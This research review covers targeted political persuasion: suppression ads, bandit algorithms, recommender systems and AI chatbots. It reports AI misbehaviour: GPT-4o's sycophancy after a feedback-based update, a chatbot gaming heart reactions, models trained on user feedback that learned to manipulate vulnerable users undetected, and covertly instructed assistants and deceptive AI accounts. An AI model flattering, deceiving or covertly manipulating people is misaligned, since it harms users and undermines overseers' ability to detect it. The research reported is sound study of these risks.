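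Clicks can be an even weaker guide to people's beliefs than to their votes. Someone may click on a political ad because they already agree with it, or because it makes them angry. Similarly, in the feed experiments, chronological feeds greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram without significantly changing their attitudes. On X, switching to the personalized feed changed both engagement and political views, but that doesn't mean the most engaging posts were the most persuasive. Platforms have shown that they can predict and increase engagement, but whether the same predictions would help a campaign change votes is largely untested.

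### Ads that discouraged voting

The largest reported effect of targeted political ads comes from an observational study, not an experiment. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026), Young Mie Kim and three colleagues examined ads that urged people to boycott the 2016 US presidential election, promoted third-party candidates to split the vote, or gave false voting instructions, such as to vote by text message. According to *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026), thousands of volunteers installed software that recorded the political ads they saw on social media during the last six weeks of the campaign. The researchers linked these records to survey answers and official voting records.

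Turnout was about 2 percent lower among people who had seen suppression ads from undisclosed sponsors than among similar people who had not. Non-White voters in battleground-state counties with large minority populations received a disproportionate share of the ads. In that group, turnout was about 14 percent lower among those who saw the ads.

Kim and colleagues could not assign the ads at random, so they weighted the two groups to match on traits such as age, income, education and ideology. Petrova writes that studying paid ads avoids the problem of people choosing their own content. But advertisers and platforms still choose who sees an ad. If they picked people who already seemed unlikely to vote, turnout would have been lower among people who saw the ads even if the ads did nothing. Matching on survey answers can't remove this bias when the platform uses information the survey didn't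 collect, such as browsing habits or the groups a person has joined.

The researchers also compared people who saw suppression ads with people who saw other political ads, and the pattern held. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect a general difference between people who get political ads and people who don't. But suppression ads seem to have gone to a different kind of voter than other political ads did, so the comparison is probably still biased.

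The size of the 14 percent figure is another reason for caution. In Acronym's experiment, months of ads against Trump lowered turnout among Trump leaners by an estimated 0.3 points. False voting instructions could lower turnout much more than criticism of a candidate, since someone who believes they have voted by text will stay home. But a drop as large as 14 percent calls for strong evidence, and an observational study can't show how much of it the ads caused.

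Even if the ads caused the whole drop, the study would not show that personalized messages work better than general ones. The group with the largest drop was also the most heavily targeted, so its members may have seen more of the ads. They may also have been easier to discourage with any message. To measure the value of the targeting, researchers would have to randomly show the same people targeted and general versions, which would be unethical with ads meant to stop people from voting.

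## When does testing across a population become modeling of the individual?

Facebook's voting reminder combined the two routes by adding pictures of each user's friends to a standard message. Many commercial systems combine them much more thoroughly, using millions of people's reactions, as in an A/B test, to choose something different for each person. How personalized the choice is depends mostly on how much data the system has about that person.

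### One algorithm, with and without user data

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that tries different options, records who responded, and increasingly shows each kind of user what worked for similar users. The context is whatever the algorithm knows about each user. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others.

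Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used a contextual-bandit algorithm to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. The algorithm picks a story for each visitor based on the available stories and the facts it has about the visitor, then updates its estimates based on whether the visitor clicks. Because it gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different story, it has to keep showing some people options that look worse, in case the early results were misleading.

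Suppose a charity's website has two appeals, one built around a child's story and the other around statistics. Half its visitors are students and half are retirees. The table shows invented numbers for the share who would donate after each appeal.

| Appeal | Students | Retirees | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 6% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Statistics | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |

The algorithm chooses an appeal at random for each of the first 400 visitors, so about 100 students and 100 retirees see each appeal. If the results match the table, six students donate after the story and two after the statistics, compared with three retirees after the story and five after the statistics. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. From then on, the algorithm shows nine out of ten visitors the appeal that has done better with their type and keeps choosing at random for the tenth. About 5.35 percent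 of visitors now donate. Once the evidence is strong enough for the algorithm to stop experimenting, the figure rises to 5.5 percent.

Now suppose the website has no data on whether a visitor is a student or a retiree. The story and the statistics each get 200 views, and the story brings in nine donations to the statistics' seven. The algorithm therefore shows the story more often to all visitors, and the donation rate approaches 4.5 percent. This is an A/B test in which the charity starts using the winner before the test is over. An ordinary A/B test would split visitors evenly until a fixed date and then show them all the winner. Choosing at random brings in donations from 4 percent of views. Testing adds half a percentage point, and knowing the visitor's type adds another full point.

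With more data, the algorithm can't keep a separate average for every type of visitor. Twenty yes-or-no facts already define more than a million types, most of which would never visit. Li and colleagues' algorithm instead gives each message a score for each person:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + bonus

The *x* values are facts about the person, and the weights *w* measure how much each fact has raised or lowered the response to this message among everyone who has seen it. The bonus is larger when few similar people have seen the message, so the algorithm tries it on more of them. Each person gets the message with the highest score.

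If the algorithm has no facts about anyone, the only *x* is a constant 1, and after *n* views the score becomes

score = responses / (*n* + 1) + α / √(*n* + 1)

where α sets how much the algorithm explores. This is essentially the message's average response rate plus a bonus that shrinks as more people see it, so everyone gets the same ranking of messages. The same algorithm can therefore run a test across a population or a model of individuals, depending on the facts it receives. In the earlier formula for the gain from personalization, adding useful facts raises *r*² from zero toward one.

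On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, an algorithm that used facts about visitors got 12.5 percent more clicks than one that did not. The advantage was larger when data were scarce, because the algorithm could apply what it learned from one visitor or story to similar ones. The comparison used visits in which Yahoo had picked stories at random, which *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) calls the "random bucket". Even a highly personalized system needs some random experiments to learn what works.

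*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) found smaller gains. The experiment used a contextual bandit to choose which charity to show each participant, who then reported how they felt about donating to it. Greenpeace was the best single choice for all participants. Showing liberals Planned Parenthood instead raised their average response by 7.2 percent, and showing conservatives the National Rifle Association raised theirs by 2.6 percent. The experiment varied the cause rather than the argument, and nobody gave real money.

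Athey and colleagues also found a conflict between getting good results during an experiment and learning from it. In their simulations, standard bandit algorithms produced worse rules for later use than a plain randomized experiment did, probably because they stopped trying some charities too soon. A modified version that kept trying every charity for longer did about 1 percent better than plain randomization. A persuader who wants a rule to use later may therefore have to show weaker messages to more people during the experiment.

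### Recommendations on Netflix

Recommendation systems use much richer data than a visitor's age or politics. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of what two million Netflix users chose from about 7,000 titles. They used it to estimate how much less people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations in simpler ways.

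| How Netflix chooses recommendations | Estimated viewing (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| At random | 84 |
| By overall popularity | 88 |
| With the personalized method of a decade ago | 96 |
| With the current personalized system | 100 |

Recommending whatever is popular uses only average responses, as an A/B test does, and gains 4 points over random choice. Using personal data adds another 12 points. In the 19-model persuasion study, by contrast, choosing the best prompt added far more than personal data did. Tastes in films probably vary more from person to person than responses to political arguments do, and Netflix has a record of what each person chose. A campaign usually has neither that much variation to work with nor such a record.

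Those figures come from a model of viewers' choices, not from an experiment that switched personalization off. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between kinds of title had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomized experiment. But the model measures how much people use a service, not what they believe.

Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. About 51 percent of the difference exists because the recipients were already more likely to watch it. Another 42 percent exists because the recommendation affects them more than it would affect the average user, and only 7 percent comes from the effect it would have on anyone. The 42 percent is a large person-by-message interaction. Because of the 51 percent, a platform that measured its influence by counting views would badly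 overestimate it.

The model learns one set of parameters from all users, rather than a separate set for each, and uses it to estimate any person's current taste from their viewing history. A new user benefits from what the model learned from two million others, but only after watching enough to build a usable history.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes how recommendation systems tend to fall back on popular titles when they have weak evidence about a person. They then behave more like a test of what works on average. In an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025, one group kept an old version of the system while the other received 60 days of improvements. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the most popular titles toward moderately popular ones. Viewing of very niche titles hardly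 changed, probably because too few people watch them for the system to learn who else would like them.

Netflix tested each improvement separately before including it. The company therefore uses population-scale experiments to choose among ways of modeling individuals and keeps the version that increases viewing most on average.

### Training a chatbot on approval

For a chatbot, the context is the conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot could add to its replies. About one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers used a million examples to build a reward model, which used up to ten earlier turns of a conversation to predict whether the next reply would get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to write replies that scored well on this prediction, helpfulness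 and safety.

In a live A/B test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, with the largest increases in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. It also became more cheerful and less helpful. Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent.

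This was close to a pure test across a population, because the chatbot had no profile of the user and the main change was a friendlier tone for everyone. But a model that reads the conversation can also learn a rule that produces different content for different people.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 seems to have strengthened such a rule. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

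OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

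OpenAI gave everyone the same model and judged it by average approval. But a model that tends to agree with its user will encourage one person's suspicion of their doctor and another's trust in theirs. Experiments across a population can therefore produce personalized messages even when nobody sets out to model individuals. Barnes had warned in *Risks from AI persuasion* that training on customer feedback would tend to create systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. Unlike a campaign's influence, this kind isn't aimed at a particular view, so it is better at strengthening existing opinions than at moving them in a chosen direction.

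OpenAI's account can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update changed several things at once, including the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI said memory had made flattery worse in some cases but found no evidence that it did so broadly.

The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to test for flattery before releases and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early.

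### Learning which users are susceptible

Training a model on user approval can teach it to flatter everyone, but it can also teach it to treat susceptible users differently. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the chatbot's conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

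In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking, gambling or theft. Most rated sound advice highly, but some, whom the researchers called "gameable", preferred encouragement to give in to temptation. The chatbot also saw notes on each user's character, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on it and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while advising everyone else appropriately.

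As in the charity example, there are two types of user and two kinds of reply, but here nobody specified which facts defined the types. In further experiments, where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues changed the clues to each user's type. When the only difference in the notes was the user's favorite color, the chatbot learned harmful behavior even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it respond more cautiously. When the starting information was identical, the chatbot could detect a user's type only through conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

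Companies have usually trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its responses, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, which lets a model learn different tricks for different people.

Averages can hide this behavior. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An A/B test that measured user approval would also miss the behavior, because the gameable users approve of the harmful replies.

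The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users. It shows that training can find and exploit susceptible people if they exist and give this kind of feedback, but not how many real users fit that description. Later work suggests that the outcome depends on the model and the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three similar settings, where half the simulated users were gameable.

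Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the general advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). This seems to be partly because the therapy prompt told the model to act as a therapist and openly described the user's vulnerability, which made larger models more careful. In the advice setting, the only clue was that some users wrote as if they wanted approval, which larger models were better at noticing and exploiting.

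In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, so size alone did not protect users. Eshuijs and colleagues think safety training helps because a model can only reinforce replies it already produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. Their method compared five replies to the same prompt, whereas Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance to be reinforced. These experiments used simulated users, and the models were small by the standards of late 2026.

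### Simulated users in place of tests

Companies want to replace A/B tests with models of people. If a language model could predict how users would respond to a message, a persuader could test thousands of messages without showing any to a real person. Testing across a population would then depend on a model of the people in it.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) checked such predictions against real headline tests. The tests came from the archive of Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. The researchers chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not, and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict how often a typical reader would click on each one. They averaged ten predictions per headline to reduce random variation.

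Phrasing the headline as a question lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39 percent of the real effect. More predictions would not remove this bias, because they would only measure the model's own response more precisely.

The researchers then used real results from other headline tests to correct the predictions. A simple linear correction still significantly underestimated the effect. Two more flexible methods estimated drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points, which were statistically compatible with the real effect. Both estimates were still about a third too small, with wide margins of error, though Spotify describes this as recovering the effect.

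Such a correction works only if the model's prediction captures everything about the message that affects people's responses, and if the relationship between predictions and real responses stays the same in the new test. A company can check both conditions on past tests but not on a new kind of message, which is where it would most like to avoid a live test. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also acknowledges that headlines are an unusually easy case, because language models were trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click. Spotify recommends using predictions to discard weak ideas before a live test, not to replace the test.

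Underestimating effects matters less to a persuader who only wants to pick the best message. If the model shrank every difference to 39 percent of its true size, the ranking would stay the same. But the 39 percent figure is for one feature averaged over 417 tests, so we can't tell from it how well the model ranks individual headlines.

Meta's reward model for heart reactions did much better on a related task. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. But Meta had trained it on a million replies that real users of the same product had seen, so it extended earlier live data more than it substituted for such data.

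Simulated users have similar problems when used to train models. *EAU* (2026) warns that they may give unreliable rewards or ignore their instructions, though *UserRL* (2025) reports that models trained with simulated users also did better with real users in some evaluations.

### What another persuader could copy

Population-scale experimentation and personalized modeling still differ in what data they need, when they need it, and how easily someone else can use the result. The table compares four systems across the range from one to the other.

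| System | Data about the recipient | When the persuader needs them | What a rival could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | None | Never | The winning message |
| Bandit with a few user types | The person's type | Before each message | The rule for each type |
| Recommendation system | A long record of behavior | Continuously | The software, but not the records |
| Chatbot trained on feedback | What the person writes | During the conversation | The whole model, if its files are available |

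All four need past responses from many people, so a large audience is an advantage in every case. But after an A/B test, the persuader can stop collecting data and show the winning ad to strangers. A rival who sees it can imitate it without paying for a test, although it may work less well on another audience or in another election. Copying a bandit's rule is harder because the rival also has to know each person's type. Someone who obtained Netflix's software would still lack its subscribers' viewing histories, and without them the system would mostly recommend what is popular.

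Chatbots weaken this link between personalization and private data. A model can learn from millions of conversations how to respond to different kinds of people, then infer what kind of person someone is from what they write. If the developer releases the model for download, anyone can use that ability on people they know nothing about. They would lack only the users' past conversations, which stay with the company that runs the chatbot.

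## Does persuasion measured in experiments survive in everyday use?

In most persuasion experiments with language models, researchers paid people to read a message or talk with a chatbot about a political issue. These experiments measure how much a message persuades the people who receive it, but not how many people a persuader could reach in ordinary life.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

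Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both at once with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked participants who already used another AI to bring a "handoff document" from it with their instructions and preferences, so the new assistant could personalize its replies. Everyone then used the assistant for four weeks to get to know it.

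For the next eight weeks, 1,422 randomly chosen participants used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation had already come up. The rest used the unmodified assistant, and in the final survey 632 of them were assigned one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while all other participants chatted about autumn.

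| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation moved people about ten times as far. The covert effect only just reached statistical significance, on a one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance. It was 0.05 points, the same as the average effect of presidential ads on opinions of a candidate that Coppock and colleagues found. Weekly surveys during the study showed no effect and no sign of one building up.

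### Limited reach and weak messages

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60 percent of the group, in about 3.4 percent of its conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up most other issues. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

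Some of those mentions did not amount to an argument for the intended side. Among people who finished the study, being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached. If the effect on them had matched the 0.36 from the overt conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or 0.18. Limited reach therefore explains a drop of about half, from 0.36 to 0.18. The further drop to 0.034 is more than fivefold and must have other causes.

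One possible explanation for the difference is that the covert messages were short. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Another is timing. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, while a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. The estimated covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the previous 24 hours, and 0.06 for openings within the previous week. These comparisons are not randomized, because people chose their own conversations, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades.

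The ten-to-one ratio therefore probably overstates the lasting difference. The researchers dropped a planned second follow-up, so the study can't show how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In the trials against expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had disappeared within five to ten months.

An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that a covert instruction can change users' views when the topic is certain to come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10. About nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

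A company could make its assistant raise a topic more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.11 less willing to keep using it. They did not trust it measurably less or send it significantly fewer messages, so the evidence that a company would lose users is so far limited to what people said they intended to do.

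The experiment doesn't compare population-scale experimentation with personalized modeling. The assistants in all three groups used the same personalization, and the covert assistant also knew which side each person was on. Because no group's assistant lacked personal data, the researchers could not measure how much those data added. They also made little use of population-scale experimentation. They refined the secret instruction by replaying old conversations, but they selected for how often and how naturally the assistant raised the topic, not for how far it changed minds. The small effect is what these methods achieved together under a cautious instruction, and a model trained to persuade might do better.

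### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, compared a commercial assistant's answers with and without personal data, but did not study users' opinions. In the last days before the November midterms, the researchers recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same election questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

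Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans). They were not told which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so repeating questions showed how much the slant changed by chance.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. On the seven-point scale, an answer with memory and one without differed by only about 0.1 points more than two answers with the same setting did. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since sources and tone hardly changed. Individual answers could shift much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory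 off, but the answer with memory on was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

This 0.10 is in standard deviations of the answers' slant, while the 0.034 from the basic income experiment is in standard deviations of people's opinions, so comparing them does not show that memory is three times as persuasive. The Princeton researchers did not measure whether reading the answers changed anyone's beliefs. A Democrat who gets a slightly more Democratic answer may already agree with all of it.

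Memory also moved answers for Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so any effect on users would be more likely to strengthen their existing opinions than to help one candidate, as with GPT-4o's flattery. The results are preliminary, and the researchers plan further audits.

### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to pay to get people into a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of persuading a voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. They began with a survey experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage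 points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks.

The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people for a chat: ads on Meta's platforms, ads there that offered $1 per conversation, and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
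| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage comes entirely from the third column, which assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect while the video keeps only 1 percent. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's survey effect would survive in a real YouTube ad, and used the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14 percent, the ad would move people by 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. They acknowledge that their assumption about chatbots may be generous, since people they recruited on Prolific engaged more than people who came through Meta.

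Chatbots are also hard to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, fewer than 1 percent had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 changed votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so recruiting all of them would change about 5,500 votes.

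Models have become more persuasive since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. On the same tuition question, a campaign-style video of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 points immediately, while conversations with four of the models raised it by an average of 20.3. The effects of the four models ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

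That is the only direct comparison with an ad in the two experiments. The researchers had also planned one on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an adjusted estimate from their earlier study, which put the ad at 5.9 points and the models at 13.6. The second experiment, which used even newer models, had no ad. The evidence that models now persuade people more than ads do in a survey is therefore good for one video on one issue and weaker beyond that.

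Chatbots that are more persuasive in conversation still have to reach voters. If their lasting effect has also grown by half, their cost per persuaded voter falls by a third, to between $32 and $49, which is still several times the $7 for an ad under the experts' median assumption.

The comparison also raises a problem for population-scale experimentation, because a persuader who changes models may have to repeat the experiments. The prompt to argue with facts and evidence, which had been the most persuasive of eight in the 19-model study, did no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

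### What people think of campaign chatbots

Campaigns that use AI may also lose goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Each participant then read about a campaign that opposed their view on that issue and wanted to contact people. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would talk to people, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

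People judged the chatbot less acceptable than the human by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future. Openly trying to persuade people had a similar negative effect and made them feel much more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to think for themselves.

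But describing the contact as a chatbot had almost no effect on how willing people said they were to take part. Nobody in the experiment heard from a campaign, so the results show what people think of the practice, not how many would answer.

Once a conversation starts, people may even be easier to persuade if they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't hold an opinion. One of the topics was whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, which few people feel strongly about. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasion between a chatbot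 that called itself an AI and one that claimed to be human. These results suggest that people can disapprove of AI outreach without resisting it any better.

### Text messages in the 2026 campaign

Campaigns could try this at scale in the midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used them in his race for Congress even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), an operative said some Republicans also planned to have AI agents phone voters.

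Few voters wrote back at length. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Another firm, Convos, had a similar rate in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, where it messaged more than a million voters for a Democratic-aligned group and had more than 10,000 conversations, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

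If 10,000 conversations had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, about 500 people would change their minds. The candidate Convos supported won by a large margin, so we can't tell from the result whether that many did. Ordinary campaign texts may achieve more just by reminding people to vote. They raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. For a million recipients, that would be 2,500 extra voters.

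The conversations may be more useful to a campaign as data than as persuasion. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns use the bots to learn what each voter wants and then use this to shape later messages. A campaign could also use the records to model individuals or to find out which arguments work on average. But the 1 percent of people who reply are self-selected, and what works on them may not work on everyone else.

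### Where are the real-world effects?

Karthik Tadepalli thinks laboratory results are a poor guide to persuasion in everyday use. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), he calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. He notes that one midterm campaign got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters its chatbot texted. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if those ads had changed many minds, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

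The reply rate is better evidence than the polls. Polling errors have many causes, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a one-point gain for Republicans. Also, a video ad made with AI isn't necessarily tested, tailored to the viewer or able to respond to the viewer's arguments. The election is evidence against an enormous effect of AI on votes, but it can't rule out a modest one.

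Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks persuading people is the "easy" part, and that it is harder to get their attention or shift a view they already hold. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

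Others doubt that experiments always overstate what AI can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that the effects are probably much weaker outside the lab, but points to the covert experiment on Reddit as an exception. The AI accounts seem to have changed minds more often than 98 percent of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own tests, where contractors rated arguments like those on the forum, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counselor. Ethics rules keep such deception out of most experiments, but a malicious persuader would readily use it. Still, people on this forum ask others to change their minds, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

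Long-term use is the largest gap in the evidence. The study lasted eight weeks, but the average person in the covert group had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued for its assigned side. People whose conversations gave the assistant more openings to raise the topic heard more of these arguments and were no more persuaded, which counts against a strong effect of repetition. But even the third of participants with the most expected openings averaged fewer than two such conversations. The study did not test a trusted assistant making the same case every few days for a year, which is closer to what Barnes had in mind.

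The evidence on trust is just as limited. Participants had used the assistant for a month before it began to argue, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasion. The estimated effect was 0.060 standard deviations among those who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who didn't. The difference was far from statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish whether trust makes an assistant more persuasive.

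Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But their assistant had to work the subject into conversations about other things. A voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure or a local judge has already raised the subject and may read nothing else about it. This is closer to the social media pilot, where the covert instruction had a clear effect for several weeks.

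Estimates of how often people use chatbots for election information depend on the measure. In polls cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 13 percent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for this purpose in the week before the 2024 election, and 39 percent of US voters said in February 2026 that they were likely to use one to learn about candidates or elections. The Princeton group puts the share of US adults who have done so at 8 to 40 percent, depending on how the question is asked. Elections make up a much smaller share of all chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every twenty weeks.

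## What does each route imply for risk?

Suppose a persuader reaches 10 million people with a strong general message that moves opinion by 1 percentage point, changing the minds of 100,000 people. If fitting the message to each person adds 0.4 points, about what personal data added in the 19-model study, another 40,000 change their minds. The general message produces most of the change, but 40,000 votes can still decide a close election. The risk also depends on who can get this power, whether outsiders can see it, and how its effects are distributed among the 10 million.

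### Who can use each route

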